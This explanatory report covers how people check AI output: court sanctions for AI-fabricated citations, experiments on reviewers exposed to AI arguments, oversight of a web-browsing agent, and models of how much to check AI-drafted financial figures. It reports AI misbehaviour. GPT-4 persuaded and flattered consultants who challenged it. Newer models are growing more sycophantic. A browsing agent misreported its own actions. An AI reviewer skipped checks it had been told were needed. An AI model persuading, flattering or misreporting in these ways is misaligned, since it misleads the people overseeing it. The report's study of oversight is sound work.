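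Some New York judges have added their own rules for lawyers who use AI. Federal magistrate judge Arlene Lindsay requires lawyers to disclose that they used AI and to certify that they have checked the accuracy of everything it drafted, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025). Florida's Supreme Court barred the state's lower courts from adding such requirements because local rules had come to vary from court to court. The signer doesn't have to show who opened which source under either approach.

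Penalties in 2026 have varied widely:

- The court that criticised the "blame game" ordered the lawyers and their firms to pay the legal fees that their opponent had spent on identifying the fabricated citations and seeking sanctions, as Barago reports.
- A federal judge barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs in a Massachusetts insurance dispute and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 in costs, as Law360 reported in *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.
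- A New York federal judge ended a case over false citations and later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

Several of these orders require the lawyer who didn't check the filing to pay the opponent's cost of checking it. Paying voluntarily may help a firm avoid further sanctions. Gordon Rees Scully Mansukhani, another large firm, paid more than $55,000 in legal fees over hallucinated cases. A bankruptcy judge in Alabama then declined to sanction the firm further, although he reprimanded the lawyer responsible. The ABA Journal reported the decision in *BigLaw firm won't be sanctioned for hallucinated cases after paying attorney fees*.

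### Better training or a record of each check

Many firms respond to such errors with more training. One firm filed a brief with invented quotations in a case about the Trump administration's mass layoffs. Its founding partner then told the court that the firm already had AI policies and would add training on verifying citations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case*. There is a good argument for training, since the drafter in *Jordan v. CHA* did not know that ChatGPT could invent whole citations, and she could have learned this from a short course.

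Sullivan & Cromwell's lawyers had received that warning repeatedly, and Deloitte had trained its staff too, but false citations still got through at both firms. These cases show that training is insufficient, even when a firm makes it compulsory and tracks who has completed it. Training may still prevent some errors, but these cases would not reveal that, because nobody reports the false citations that a trained lawyer removes in time.

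Sullivan & Cromwell could establish which lawyers had finished the training modules, but Dietderich mentioned no comparable record of who had opened the cases cited in the motion. With such a record, a partner about to sign could have seen which citations nobody had checked. Each entry would give the citation, the version of the document, who opened the source and when, and the page and passage that support the claim. To complete the entry for the *Soundview* quotation, a reviewer would have had to find the quoted sentence in the decision.

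The main objection is the time involved. Hopkins points out that a tool that saves ten minutes of drafting may create fifteen minutes of checking for an experienced colleague. But most of that time goes on the check itself, which lawyers already have a duty to do. If reading the relevant part of a case takes ten minutes and noting the result takes one, a motion with 60 citations needs ten hours of checking and one hour of record-keeping.

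More seriously, people can fill in a record without doing the work, particularly when a deadline is close. A column of ticks would be little better than a signature. Requiring the supporting passage makes faking the record harder, though an AI system could supply a plausible passage too. The partner who signs can test the record by looking for a few randomly chosen passages in their sources.

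## Experiments on reviewers who see the AI's arguments and working

An AI system can help people check its output by giving reasons for a recommendation, answering questions about an analysis, or listing the steps it took. This material could help a reviewer find an error, but it could also persuade them to accept one. Three groups of researchers have studied what happens in practice.

### Consultants who questioned GPT-4

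Consultants at Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4, a model from 2023, to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. Kate Kellogg of MIT and colleagues logged the conversations to see what happened when consultants questioned GPT-4's analysis.

Accounts of the study give different figures for its size. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* reports 4,339 prompts and 72 consultants who tried to validate the output. Skills4Good AI's *Is AI Persuasion Bombing You* reports 244 consultants and 132 attempts at validation. The figures are consistent if 244 consultants did the task and 72 of them made the 132 attempts. The prompts may have come from all 244 consultants, at about 18 per person, since 72 people would have had to write about 60 each.

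The researchers sorted the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies into three categories from classical rhetoric:

- Appeals to credibility included apologising for an error while calling it minor, and setting out calculations step by step.
- Appeals to logic included precise figures and comparisons that supported the original answer.
- Appeals to emotion included agreeing with the consultant and writing "we", as if the two were partners.

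When a consultant first questioned the recommendation, GPT-4 usually added statistics to support it. If the consultant persisted, the replies became more apologetic and flattering but kept the same conclusion. Further questions produced a wider mix of all three appeals. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* describes users receiving large amounts of data they had not asked for. The extra data slows checking even for a consultant who isn't persuaded, because each new figure is another claim to verify.

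The categories are broad, however, and a model that defends a correct answer with accurate figures is also appealing to logic. The education researcher Stephen Downes doubts that the test has a correct answer. If it doesn't, sticking to a recommendation is not necessarily a mistake. The categories also describe what the model wrote, so they don't show how often it talked a consultant into an error.

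Newer models may be more likely to give way when challenged. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tested models by arguing with them over several turns, sometimes for the right answer and sometimes against it. It found a trend towards sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, in newer models. Owen Queen retested known weaknesses, including in models from late 2026, and also found that this tendency had grown. Neither test repeated the consultants' task, so it is uncertain how a current model would respond to a sceptical consultant. Either way, a reviewer learns little from the response, because a model may defend a wrong answer or abandon a right one.

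### Recommendations with and without reasons

The consultants' study could not separate the effect of GPT-4's arguments from the effect of its advice. An experiment at MIT Solve, which runs funding competitions for social projects, compared the two. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 people screen 48 entries to a health equity competition. Each screener decided whether an entry met the minimum standard for the next round.

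The researchers randomly assigned each screener to two of three conditions: no AI advice, a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or a recommendation with written reasons. The reasons were plausible text that did not reveal how GPT-4 reached its recommendation.

Four experts' decisions were the standard for judging the screeners. The agreement figures below come from the technology company Okoone, and the findings on quality come from Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*.

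| | Decisions that matched GPT-4's recommendation | Quality of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 54% | Baseline |
| Recommendation only | About 75% | Better than baseline |
| Recommendation with reasons | About 75% | No improvement, and more good entries rejected |

The percentages measure agreement with GPT-4's recommendations, not error rates. The 54% is how often people who had not seen the recommendation happened to reach the same decision. An earlier version of the research, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), found that screeners with either kind of AI advice did better than those without. The newer version found an improvement only with the bare recommendations. In both versions, adding reasons to a recommendation did not improve decisions.

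The reasons did change which mistakes people made. According to Okoone, screeners who saw them let fewer weak entries through but rejected substantially more of the entries that the experts wanted to keep. A single accuracy figure may not show this change. For a competition looking for unusual ideas, wrongly rejecting a good entry may be the worse mistake, because nobody looks at the entry again. MIT Solve wants to guard against such rejections in future rounds, and it said in *Did AI Get It Right?* that it was not ready to use AI-written reasons in feedback to applicants.

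When GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on subjective criteria, screeners followed it 12 percentage points more often if they saw its reasons. On factual criteria, seeing the reasons made no significant difference. Screeners who clicked more on GPT-4's factual objections overruled them more often, particularly when they could read the reasons. But they may have clicked more because they already had doubts, so this doesn't prove that closer reading would make others more critical.

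Lane and colleagues found that experts and non-experts responded similarly, but they counted people as experts if they worked for, sponsored or reviewed for MIT Solve, which is not the same as expertise in health. DHInsights reports a study of skin conditions in which trained clinicians resisted wrong AI explanations much better than lay people did. Knowledge of the subject may therefore protect reviewers more than experience of the process.

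### When an explanation helps

AI explanations improve decisions on some tasks. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested them on visual puzzles and on logic questions from the US law school admission test. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) reports the study's figures.

In one experiment, 27 people answered each visual puzzle three times. They got 37.0% right on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, though it did not improve their accuracy.

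On the logic questions, explanations helped people score higher than the AI, whose answers were right 60% of the time. People who saw only those answers scored 48.5%, while people who also saw a language model's explanations scored 72.5%.

The difference may come from how hard the explanations were to check, though the two experiments also used different models and styles of explanation. A reader who is told that an argument confuses correlation with cause can look at the argument and see whether it does. A written explanation of a visual pattern is harder to compare with the picture. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes a reading task in which checking the AI's explanation was as hard as doing the reading. People tended to accept the AI's decision without examining the explanation.

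More persuasive explanations don't solve this problem. Science to Startup summarises a large experiment in which researchers varied how persuasive the explanations were. None of the explanations meaningfully improved accuracy over the AI's prediction alone, and they made people rely more on the AI whether it was right or wrong.

Stated confidence may be more useful than explanations in some cases. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* also compared explanations with a number showing how likely the AI's answer was to be right. On the visual puzzles, people who saw the number recovered from 37.5% of the AI's errors, compared with 16.2% for those who saw a language model's explanation. With only 20 people in each group, the differences in recovery were not statistically significant. On the logic questions, people recovered more often with the explanation (47.5%) than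 with the number (35.0%). *Engaging with AI* (2025) also found that stated confidence helped people rely on correct advice and reject incorrect advice, while detailed reasoning had little effect.

### Checking a web-browsing agent

An AI agent that uses a web browser leaves a record of the pages it visited and the actions it took. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied whether people can use this record to find errors. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, ran three studies using Microsoft's Magentic-UI agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

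In the first study, participants supervised several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the right answer. In another task, the agent recorded adding three items to an online food order when it had added two. The participant read the record and believed it. Because the agent had produced the record, it was not independent evidence of what the agent had done.

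The second study tested three ways of summarising a finished task. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text linked its claims to screenshots, and a checklist showed the requirements the answer had to meet and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. Each display was used with different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. The checklist also took longest, at almost nine minutes per task, compared with six and a half for the others.

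People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process had been reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this mistake because it shows that the plan made sense but not whether the agent carried out each step correctly.

For the third study, the researchers added the checklist to the full record and linked each item to the relevant evidence. Twelve new participants used both this display and the original one, judging two right answers and two wrong answers with each. The counts in the table can be calculated from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.

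| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Participants caught errors about 41 seconds faster with the new display, but did not catch more of them. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77% only because there were two fewer false alarms. Participants who missed an error with the new display were more confident in their decision than those who missed one with the original.

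The researchers express these differences as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual results vary), then reduced slightly to correct for small samples. The average time taken to catch an error fell by 41 seconds, and the standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so g was −0.67 before the correction and −0.65 after it. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The effect was 0.18 on accuracy and 0.85 on confidence in missed errors.

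With so few participants, all three estimates are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from −1.54 to 0.12 for time, so the display may not have saved any. For accuracy it runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the display could have done medium-sized harm or brought a large benefit. For confidence it runs from 0.01 to 1.88, which barely excludes no effect. The time and confidence calculations also treat answers from the same person as if they came from different people, which may make these ranges too narrow. As a rule of thumb, a study would need about 500 independent judgements per display to detect an effect of 0.18 reliably, and this one had 48.

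The extra confidence may have come from the green ticks in the new display, which marked each requirement that the agent had met according to its own record. If the record was wrong, the tick was wrong too. However, participants could use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a benefit of the display for people who check less thoroughly.

### Evidence for four design choices

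One option is for reviewers to decide before they see the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that making people think before they accept AI advice can reduce overreliance. In five experiments with 3,132 people, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked difficult questions and arranged for the AI's advice to be wrong. People with access to the advice almost stopped saying "I don't know", even when it simply appeared on the screen. They were right about a third as often as people without AI, yet nearly twice as confident. Rewarding accuracy and penalising errors reduced the problem but did not remove it.

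Deciding first doesn't always help. The 27 people who solved visual puzzles had already answered alone, and the explanations still made them more confident without making them more accurate. Deciding first also means the reviewer has to do the task before getting any help. That is reasonable for a pass-or-fail decision on a short application but would cancel most of the time saved on a long report. For a report, the reviewer could decide first on just a few important conclusions.

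Another option is to show reviewers sources instead of arguments. The logic questions support this indirectly, since explanations helped when readers could check them against a text. The results for the browsing agent are less encouraging. People found more errors with linked evidence than with a flowchart, but some accepted a wrong answer because they could see evidence for it. One participant pointed out that the links only let people check the path the agent had taken, and the web has many other sources. A reviewer who wants to know what the agent overlooked has to search separately.

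The evidence for listing assumptions is similarly mixed. Participants in the second study liked the lists, and two used them to find errors. The checklist did best in that study, but the display that included it did not help people catch more errors in the third. That display also added ticks, highlights and links, so the effect of the assumptions alone can't be determined from the third study. A version that lists assumptions without ticking off requirements would be worth testing.

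Finally, reviewers can challenge the output outside the conversation that produced it. Kellogg and colleagues recommend this, which is sensible because an outside source does not come with the model's arguments. But their study observed conversations and did not compare consultants who checked inside the chat with those who checked outside it. They also recommend using separate AI "judges" to criticise outputs. A judge would not be defending its own earlier answers, but it can make mistakes, as the PwC test of citation checkers showed, and it may share the first model's errors.

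### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in recruitment and credit scoring. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output correctly and override it. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

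Article 14 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone it to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. It would generally cover a system that screens job applicants, but would not normally cover a consultant's analysis of clothing brands.

Knowing about automation bias is unlikely to be enough to make overseers override wrong outputs. The students in Skitka's flight experiment knew that the computer aid was less reliable than the gauges and still followed most of its wrong instructions. Adding an explanation may not be enough either, because GPT-4's reasons led MIT Solve's screeners to reject more good entries. A provider could get better evidence by giving overseers a mix of right and wrong outputs, with and without the explanation, and counting how many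 of the wrong ones they override.

When a system remotely identifies someone from biometric data, such as their face, the Act requires at least two people to verify the match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The two checks will be more independent if neither person sees the other's conclusion first.

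## Financial documents: how much to check and what can go unchecked

Banks and fund managers use AI to copy fees out of fund documents, compare account balances and summarise company filings. One batch of documents can contain hundreds of figures, and checking each against its source may take more time than the AI saved. Two papers try to quantify how much checking is worthwhile. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates how many minutes to spend on one draft, and *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) measures how much of an AI tool's output a person still has to inspect. Each paper has a single author, working independently, and both need replication before a firm relies on their exact figures.

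### Time saved and errors let through

Lijo imagines two analysts who use the same AI model to draft a one-page brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. One compares the draft with three companies' filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six minutes. Measured by time alone, the analyst who checked nothing is far more productive, but somebody else will have to find the two wrong figures.

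Lijo therefore measures time saved and excess escaped defects. Time saved is the reduction in working time when people use the tool, as a share of the time they take without it. Excess escaped defects is the share of finished documents with an error when people use the tool, minus the share when they work without it. This difference can be negative, since the tool may also catch mistakes that people would have made. An auditor who doesn't know which documents involved AI checks both groups for errors.

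If a tool saves time but lets more errors through, whether to use it depends on how long those errors take to fix later. The break-even time to fix an error is the minutes saved per task divided by the extra errors let through per task. Suppose a tool saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors per 100 tasks. Over 100 tasks it saves 1,800 minutes, so it is worth using only if each extra error takes less than 600 minutes, or ten hours, to fix.

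The break-even time can be much shorter. Lijo applied the measure to an earlier experiment in which researchers gave consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% answered correctly. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes, but only 60% answered correctly. On average, they saved 11.5 minutes but gave 0.245 more wrong answers per person, so the AI helped only if someone could catch and undo a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes.

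Review time also limits how much faster AI can make a job. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, an expert needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review an AI's attempt. Even if the AI drafted instantly and made no mistakes, an expert who reviewed every draft would work at most 3.7 times as fast. OpenAI's announcement said frontier models were roughly 100 times faster than experts, but that figure includes only the model's time.

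### How long to check one draft

Lijo's formula finds the point at which another minute of checking costs more than it saves. It uses four quantities:

- q is the chance that the draft contains an error.
- k is the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there.
- R is the number of minutes it takes to repair an error found during checking.
- c is the number of minutes an error costs if it escapes.

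The formula assumes that the reviewer searches steadily and has no idea where the error might be. It comes from the search theory Bernard Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s. After V minutes, the chance that the reviewer has still not found an existing error is e^(−V/k). If k is five minutes, that chance is 37% after five minutes and 14% after ten.

The chance that the draft contains an error and the reviewer has not found it is therefore q × e^(−V/k). During the next minute, the reviewer has roughly a one in k chance of finding such an error. Finding it saves c − R minutes, because the repair replaces the later cost. The next minute is worth spending as long as it saves more than a minute on average:

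q × e^(−V/k) × (c − R) / k > 1

The reviewer should therefore continue until the chance of an unfound error has fallen to k/(c − R). Call this threshold q₀:

q₀ = k / (c − R)

Setting q × e^(−V/k) equal to q₀ and solving for V gives the best checking time, where ln is the natural logarithm:

V* = k ln(q / q₀)

If q is already at or below q₀, the best checking time is zero.

In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find, ten minutes to repair and 600 minutes to put right if it escapes. Catching it therefore saves 590 minutes of repair, and the threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%. A draft with a 10% chance of error is at 11.8 times that threshold. The natural logarithm of 11.8 is 2.47, and multiplying it by five minutes gives about 12 minutes of checking.

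### Why a better model saves time but lets through as many errors

Under this rule, the reviewer stops when the chance of an unfound error falls to q₀. A better draft starts closer to q₀, so the reviewer stops sooner, with the same remaining risk. The table uses the costs from Lijo's example.

| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Share of errors caught | Drafts with an escaped defect |
|---|---|---|---|
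| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 96% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 0.5% |

Replacing a model that is wrong 10% of the time with one that is wrong 1% of the time saves 11.5 minutes per draft but does not change the number of escaped defects. Quality improves only when the model's error rate falls below the threshold and checking stops.

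The table also shows why a reviewer's catch rate is a poor measure of their work. If only one draft in 100 has an error and the costs are as Lijo assumes, a reviewer who catches 15% of errors is spending the right amount of time, even though they look careless.

A firm can reduce escaped defects by making errors easier to find. If page references cut k from five minutes to two and a half, the threshold falls to 0.42%. A draft with a 10% chance of an error then needs about eight minutes of checking instead of 12, and half as many defects escape. The firm therefore has good reason to ask an AI tool for exact sources, even when they don't make it more accurate.

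### What the formula assumes

The formula depends on five assumptions.

| Assumption | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|
| A draft has at most one error that matters | The formula does not directly apply, because reviewers may find several errors together |
| The reviewer finds errors at a steady rate | Checking time no longer follows the logarithm, and the share of escaped defects varies with the model |
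| A repaired draft is correct | More defects escape, because some repairs fail |
| The reviewer knows the error rate and counts the full cost of an escaped defect | The reviewer checks for too long or too short a time |
| The reviewer fixes the checking time in advance and reads the whole draft | The share of escaped defects is no longer constant |

Lijo also calculated the results without the last assumption, so that the reviewer stops at the first error. Defects then escape in 0.60% of drafts when the model is wrong 30% of the time and in 0.84% when it is wrong 2% of the time, so slightly more defects escape with the better model.

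The assumption of a steady search is also a simplification. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), which uses a similar model of how thoroughly a worker should verify, allows for the effort to rise as checking gets deeper. Reviewers catch obvious errors first and may need to redo a calculation or ask an expert to find the rest. The formula also leaves out false alarms, which add repair time without removing any errors.

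The assumption about costs may be the least realistic in business, because the reviewer often doesn't bear the consequences of an error that gets through. Suppose an error will take up 600 minutes of the client's time, but the consultant counts only 60 of them. With the other figures unchanged, the consultant's threshold rises from 0.85% to 10%, so a consultant who followed the formula would not check a draft with a 10% chance of an error at all. A firm can correct for this by setting the checking time itself, but it needs an estimate of the time lost later to a missed error, and Lijo doesn't provide one.

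### An AI reviewer that expected too few errors

The formula predicts that trusting a model too much wastes more time than trusting it too little. Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time and the reviewer believes it is wrong 1% of the time. The reviewer checks for less than a minute instead of 12 and misses ten times as many defects. This mistake wastes an average of 33.5 minutes per draft, including the time lost later to those defects. A reviewer who overestimates the error rate tenfold wastes only seven minutes.

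Lijo tested how excessive trust affects an AI reviewer. The drafts were briefs that gave revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies, based on quarterly reports filed after the AI models' training data was collected. Some contained a seeded error, which is a known error planted to test whether a reviewer catches it. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed the drafts and could look up figures in the companies' statements. Its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each escaped error as ten hours. A full check took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, and was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts had an error.

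In the main comparison, 12 of 40 drafts (30%) had a seeded error. The reviewer corrected all 12 when Lijo told it the true error rate. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it checked about seven fewer of the nine figures, and nine of the 40 briefs (22.5%) still had a wrong figure. Based on the time estimates in its instructions, checking less saved about 21 minutes per draft but caused 135 minutes of lost time later.

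The reviewer corrected every error whose line it looked up, so the errors that remained were all in lines it never looked up. Lijo warned the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified, but this barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing. Wrong figures remained in 17.5% of those briefs.

The formula predicts that checking time rises gradually with the error rate, but in 96% of reviews where the AI knew the true rate, it checked either all nine figures or none. Partial checks would have been useful, since a single lookup caught about a third of the seeded errors. Full checks caught every error because the brief had only nine lines to check. The formula assumes that the search is never complete, so it fits a long report better than a short table.

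The experiment tested one reviewer model, not people, with the costs written into its instructions, and it was large enough to detect only big effects. Some evidence suggests that people behave similarly. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, participants searched images for target letters while a mock AI model drew boxes around supposed targets. Those who overestimated the model's accuracy did much worse at finding the targets it had missed.

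However, people often trust a reliable system too little. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes a general finding that people rely more on automation as it gets more reliable, but not by as much as the improvement justifies. It therefore makes sense to tell reviewers the true error rate, because they may otherwise check too much or too little.

### How many clean audits are needed before checking can stop

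A firm can stop checking once the model's error rate is below q₀, but it has to estimate that rate from its own audits. If the true rate were exactly q₀ (0.85%), each draft would have a 99.15% chance of being correct, and the chance that 352 drafts were all correct would be 5%. A firm that audits 352 drafts and finds no errors can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than q₀.

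As a rule of thumb, the number of clean audits needed is three divided by the threshold. A plan that allows for one error needs about 560 audits instead of 352. If a missed error takes up 6,000 minutes instead of 600, the threshold falls to 0.083% and the firm needs about 3,600 clean audits. For errors that serious, many firms will never have enough evidence to stop checking.

The audited figures must come from the same kind of task and from separate documents, since 352 figures from a few similar filings are much weaker evidence. The audits must also be thorough, because one that misses an error counts as clean. The count must start again with each new model version. Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) summarises the expectations for AI published by FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms. The law firm suggests testing before deployment and again as models or their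 uses change. Monitoring must continue after that, for the reasons given in the case on false citations in court.

Lijo's experiment includes a task on which checking could have stopped. Apart from the seeded errors, the 140 briefs drafted by Claude Haiku 5.5 contained no mistakes. At the prices in the reviewer's instructions, about 67 clean audits would have been enough to justify stopping. Having Sonnet review Haiku's drafts corrected nothing, took 3.2 times as long and cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the briefs alone.

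### Passing a demonstration and passing in production

Lijo's formula gives every draft from the same model the same checking time. A reviewer can do better if the AI tool indicates which of its figures are most likely to be wrong. Ahuja tested how well tools do this on six kinds of work:

- extracting 12 fields from a fund's terms
- screening names against a reference list
- deciding whether a closing balance agrees with the transactions, and by how much it is out
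- classifying clients under EU investment rules
- summarising a filing, with a source for each claim
- comparing fees and withdrawal terms across several funds

Ahuja tested four AI models on each kind of work in three set-ups, for a total of 72 configurations. In the first set-up, the model only had to do the task. In the second, it also had to cite a passage and state its confidence for each answer, and to decline if the document contained no answer. The third added a second pass in which the model checked its own work. Ahuja ran each configuration three times, which produced 5,093 scored elements, such as a fee or a yes-or-no answer.

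The demonstration standard required a configuration to get everything right once, on one case. The production standard required at least 99% accuracy across all cases and runs, identical answers when the same task was repeated, and at least 95% groundedness, which is the share of cited passages that occur in the source. The tool's stated confidence also had to separate right answers from wrong ones reasonably well.

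Of the 72 configurations, 57 passed the demonstration standard and 32 passed the production standard. Of the 25 that passed only the demonstration standard, 22 were not accurate enough over repeated use, and the other three failed the production standard only because their answers changed between runs.

A demonstration can mislead, as one model's results on checking balances show. It got 92.7% of elements right overall but only 31.9% when checking balances. It did about as well as a coin toss at saying whether a balance agreed, and much worse at giving the size of the difference. Someone who tried it once with a yes-or-no question could easily have seen a correct answer.

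The standards are Ahuja's own, and another practitioner might set different ones. For four of the six kinds of work, Ahuja used a program to generate the documents, so the correct answers were known in advance. These documents were tidier than real ones, so results on real documents would probably be worse.

Even so, one answer in the answer key was wrong. It classified a client as meeting size tests that the client failed. Ahuja's scoring had therefore penalised two models for being right, while another looked perfect because it made the same mistake. The data had passed every automatic check, and Ahuja found the problem only after noticing an implausible result.

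### Setting a confidence threshold

Review burden is the share of a tool's output that a person must inspect to keep errors below a set limit. Ahuja set the limit at 1% of elements. The reviewer starts with the lowest-confidence answers and stops at a confidence threshold, leaving the answers above it unchecked.

A firm has to choose the threshold using different cases from the ones it uses to test it. Suppose it knows the right answers for 1,000 figures and starts with the documents containing half of them. If a person corrects the 240 figures with less than 90% confidence, four errors remain among the other 260. That is 0.8% of the 500 figures, so a threshold of 90% meets the limit. The firm then applies the same threshold to the other 500 figures. If seven errors remain this time, the rate is 1.4%, which exceeds the limit. Had the firm chosen the threshold using all 1,000 figures, it would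 have missed this problem, because it would have fitted the threshold to errors it already knew about.

Ahuja used this method to estimate the review burden of each set-up.

| | Review burden | Error limit held | Time per run | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% | 20 of 20 configurations | 9.7 seconds | 96.2% |
| With citations and confidence | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 seconds | 94.8% |
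| With self-checking as well | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 seconds | 94.8% |

Asking the tools for citations and confidence roughly halved the review burden by letting reviewers skip some answers, but it didn't make the tools more accurate. Errors exceeded the limit in three of 20 configurations, so a firm should test the threshold on its own documents before relying on it.

Self-checking is harder to justify, mainly because it brought no detectable gain in accuracy. It also took 2.3 times as long as the plain set-up, though the extra 12 seconds hardly matter if a person then spends several minutes on review. It did raise groundedness from 93.3% to 95.2%, which could help a firm that needs to trace every figure. Ahuja treats self-checking as the only set-up that failed to keep to the error limit, but it stayed within the limit in only one fewer configuration than the set-up with citations and confidence.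 That difference is too small to show that self-checking makes a threshold less reliable.

The 100% figure for plain tools also has exceptions. Without stated confidence, a reviewer can't tell which answers to skip, but can still estimate how often the tool is wrong overall. In Ahuja's tests, every model extracted the fund fields without error. By Lijo's audit rule, about 300 independent audits with no errors would show with 95% confidence that the error rate was below 1%, and the firm could then stop checking every answer on that task.

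A threshold works only if wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones. This can be true even when a tool is badly calibrated, meaning that its confidence doesn't match its accuracy. For example, a threshold of 97% would perfectly separate the answers of a tool that always gave 99% confidence when right and 95% when wrong. Ahuja measured this separation as the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The average was 0.63 with citations and confidence and 0.65 with self-checking, both below Ahuja's production standard of 0.70. For summaries of real filings it was 0.52, so confidence was almost useless for identifying which claims were wrong.

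Confidently wrong answers are a particular problem with financial figures. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) asked three small open models numerical questions about company filings and repeated each question eight times. Of the answers that stayed the same every time, 15% to 23% were wrong. Wang also asked the models whether their answers were right and ranked the answers by their responses. Reviewing the 20% ranked least reliable caught only 32% to 37% of all the errors. Larger models may do better, but Wang did not test any.

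Reading signals from inside the model raised that share to 45% for one of the three models, but a firm can't read those signals when it uses a model through another company's service. Wang also had to train the detector separately for each kind of question.

### Reviewing everything or reviewing selectively

Full review can catch confidently wrong answers because it doesn't depend on the tool's confidence. It is the better choice when a single miss could be very serious. In Ahuja's name-screening task, for example, a missed match would be a regulatory incident, while a false alarm would only take up staff time. Full review also suits tables short enough for a person to check completely, and work that is much quicker to check than to do by hand.

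Reviewers can miss errors even when they check every element, but Ahuja's estimates assume that a person who inspects an element corrects any error in it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos and caught 44% of the planted errors, while disputing 10% of the correct assessments. If reviewers of financial documents did no better, full review of Ahuja's plain tools would reduce the average error rate from 3.8% to about 2.1%, still twice the limit. Reviewers would need to catch about 74% of errors to meet the limit.

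The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US public companies, warns that an auditor can examine every transaction and still miss a serious misstatement. The auditor may use the wrong procedure or fail to recognise an error in a document they have read. For instance, confirming the debts a company has recorded can't reveal debts it left out.

People also miss more errors when errors are rare, as they should be with a good AI tool. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images. When one image in ten showed a cancerous cell, students missed 51% of those cells. Taking a majority vote among seven students slightly increased the misses, because most students missed the typical cancerous cell. A firm that adds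 reviewers should therefore investigate a figure if even one reviewer questions it, and accept more false alarms.

Seeded errors may make full review more effective. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for a letter that appeared in only 10% of displays. They found more of the real targets when the researchers mixed in extra displays with a planted target and showed the answer afterwards. False alarms stayed below 2.2%. The benefit depended on the planted targets resembling the real ones, so seeded errors in a fund document should look like the tool's own mistakes, such as a fee from the wrong year. Finding letters is much simpler than reading accounts, so the effect may not be as large in financial review.

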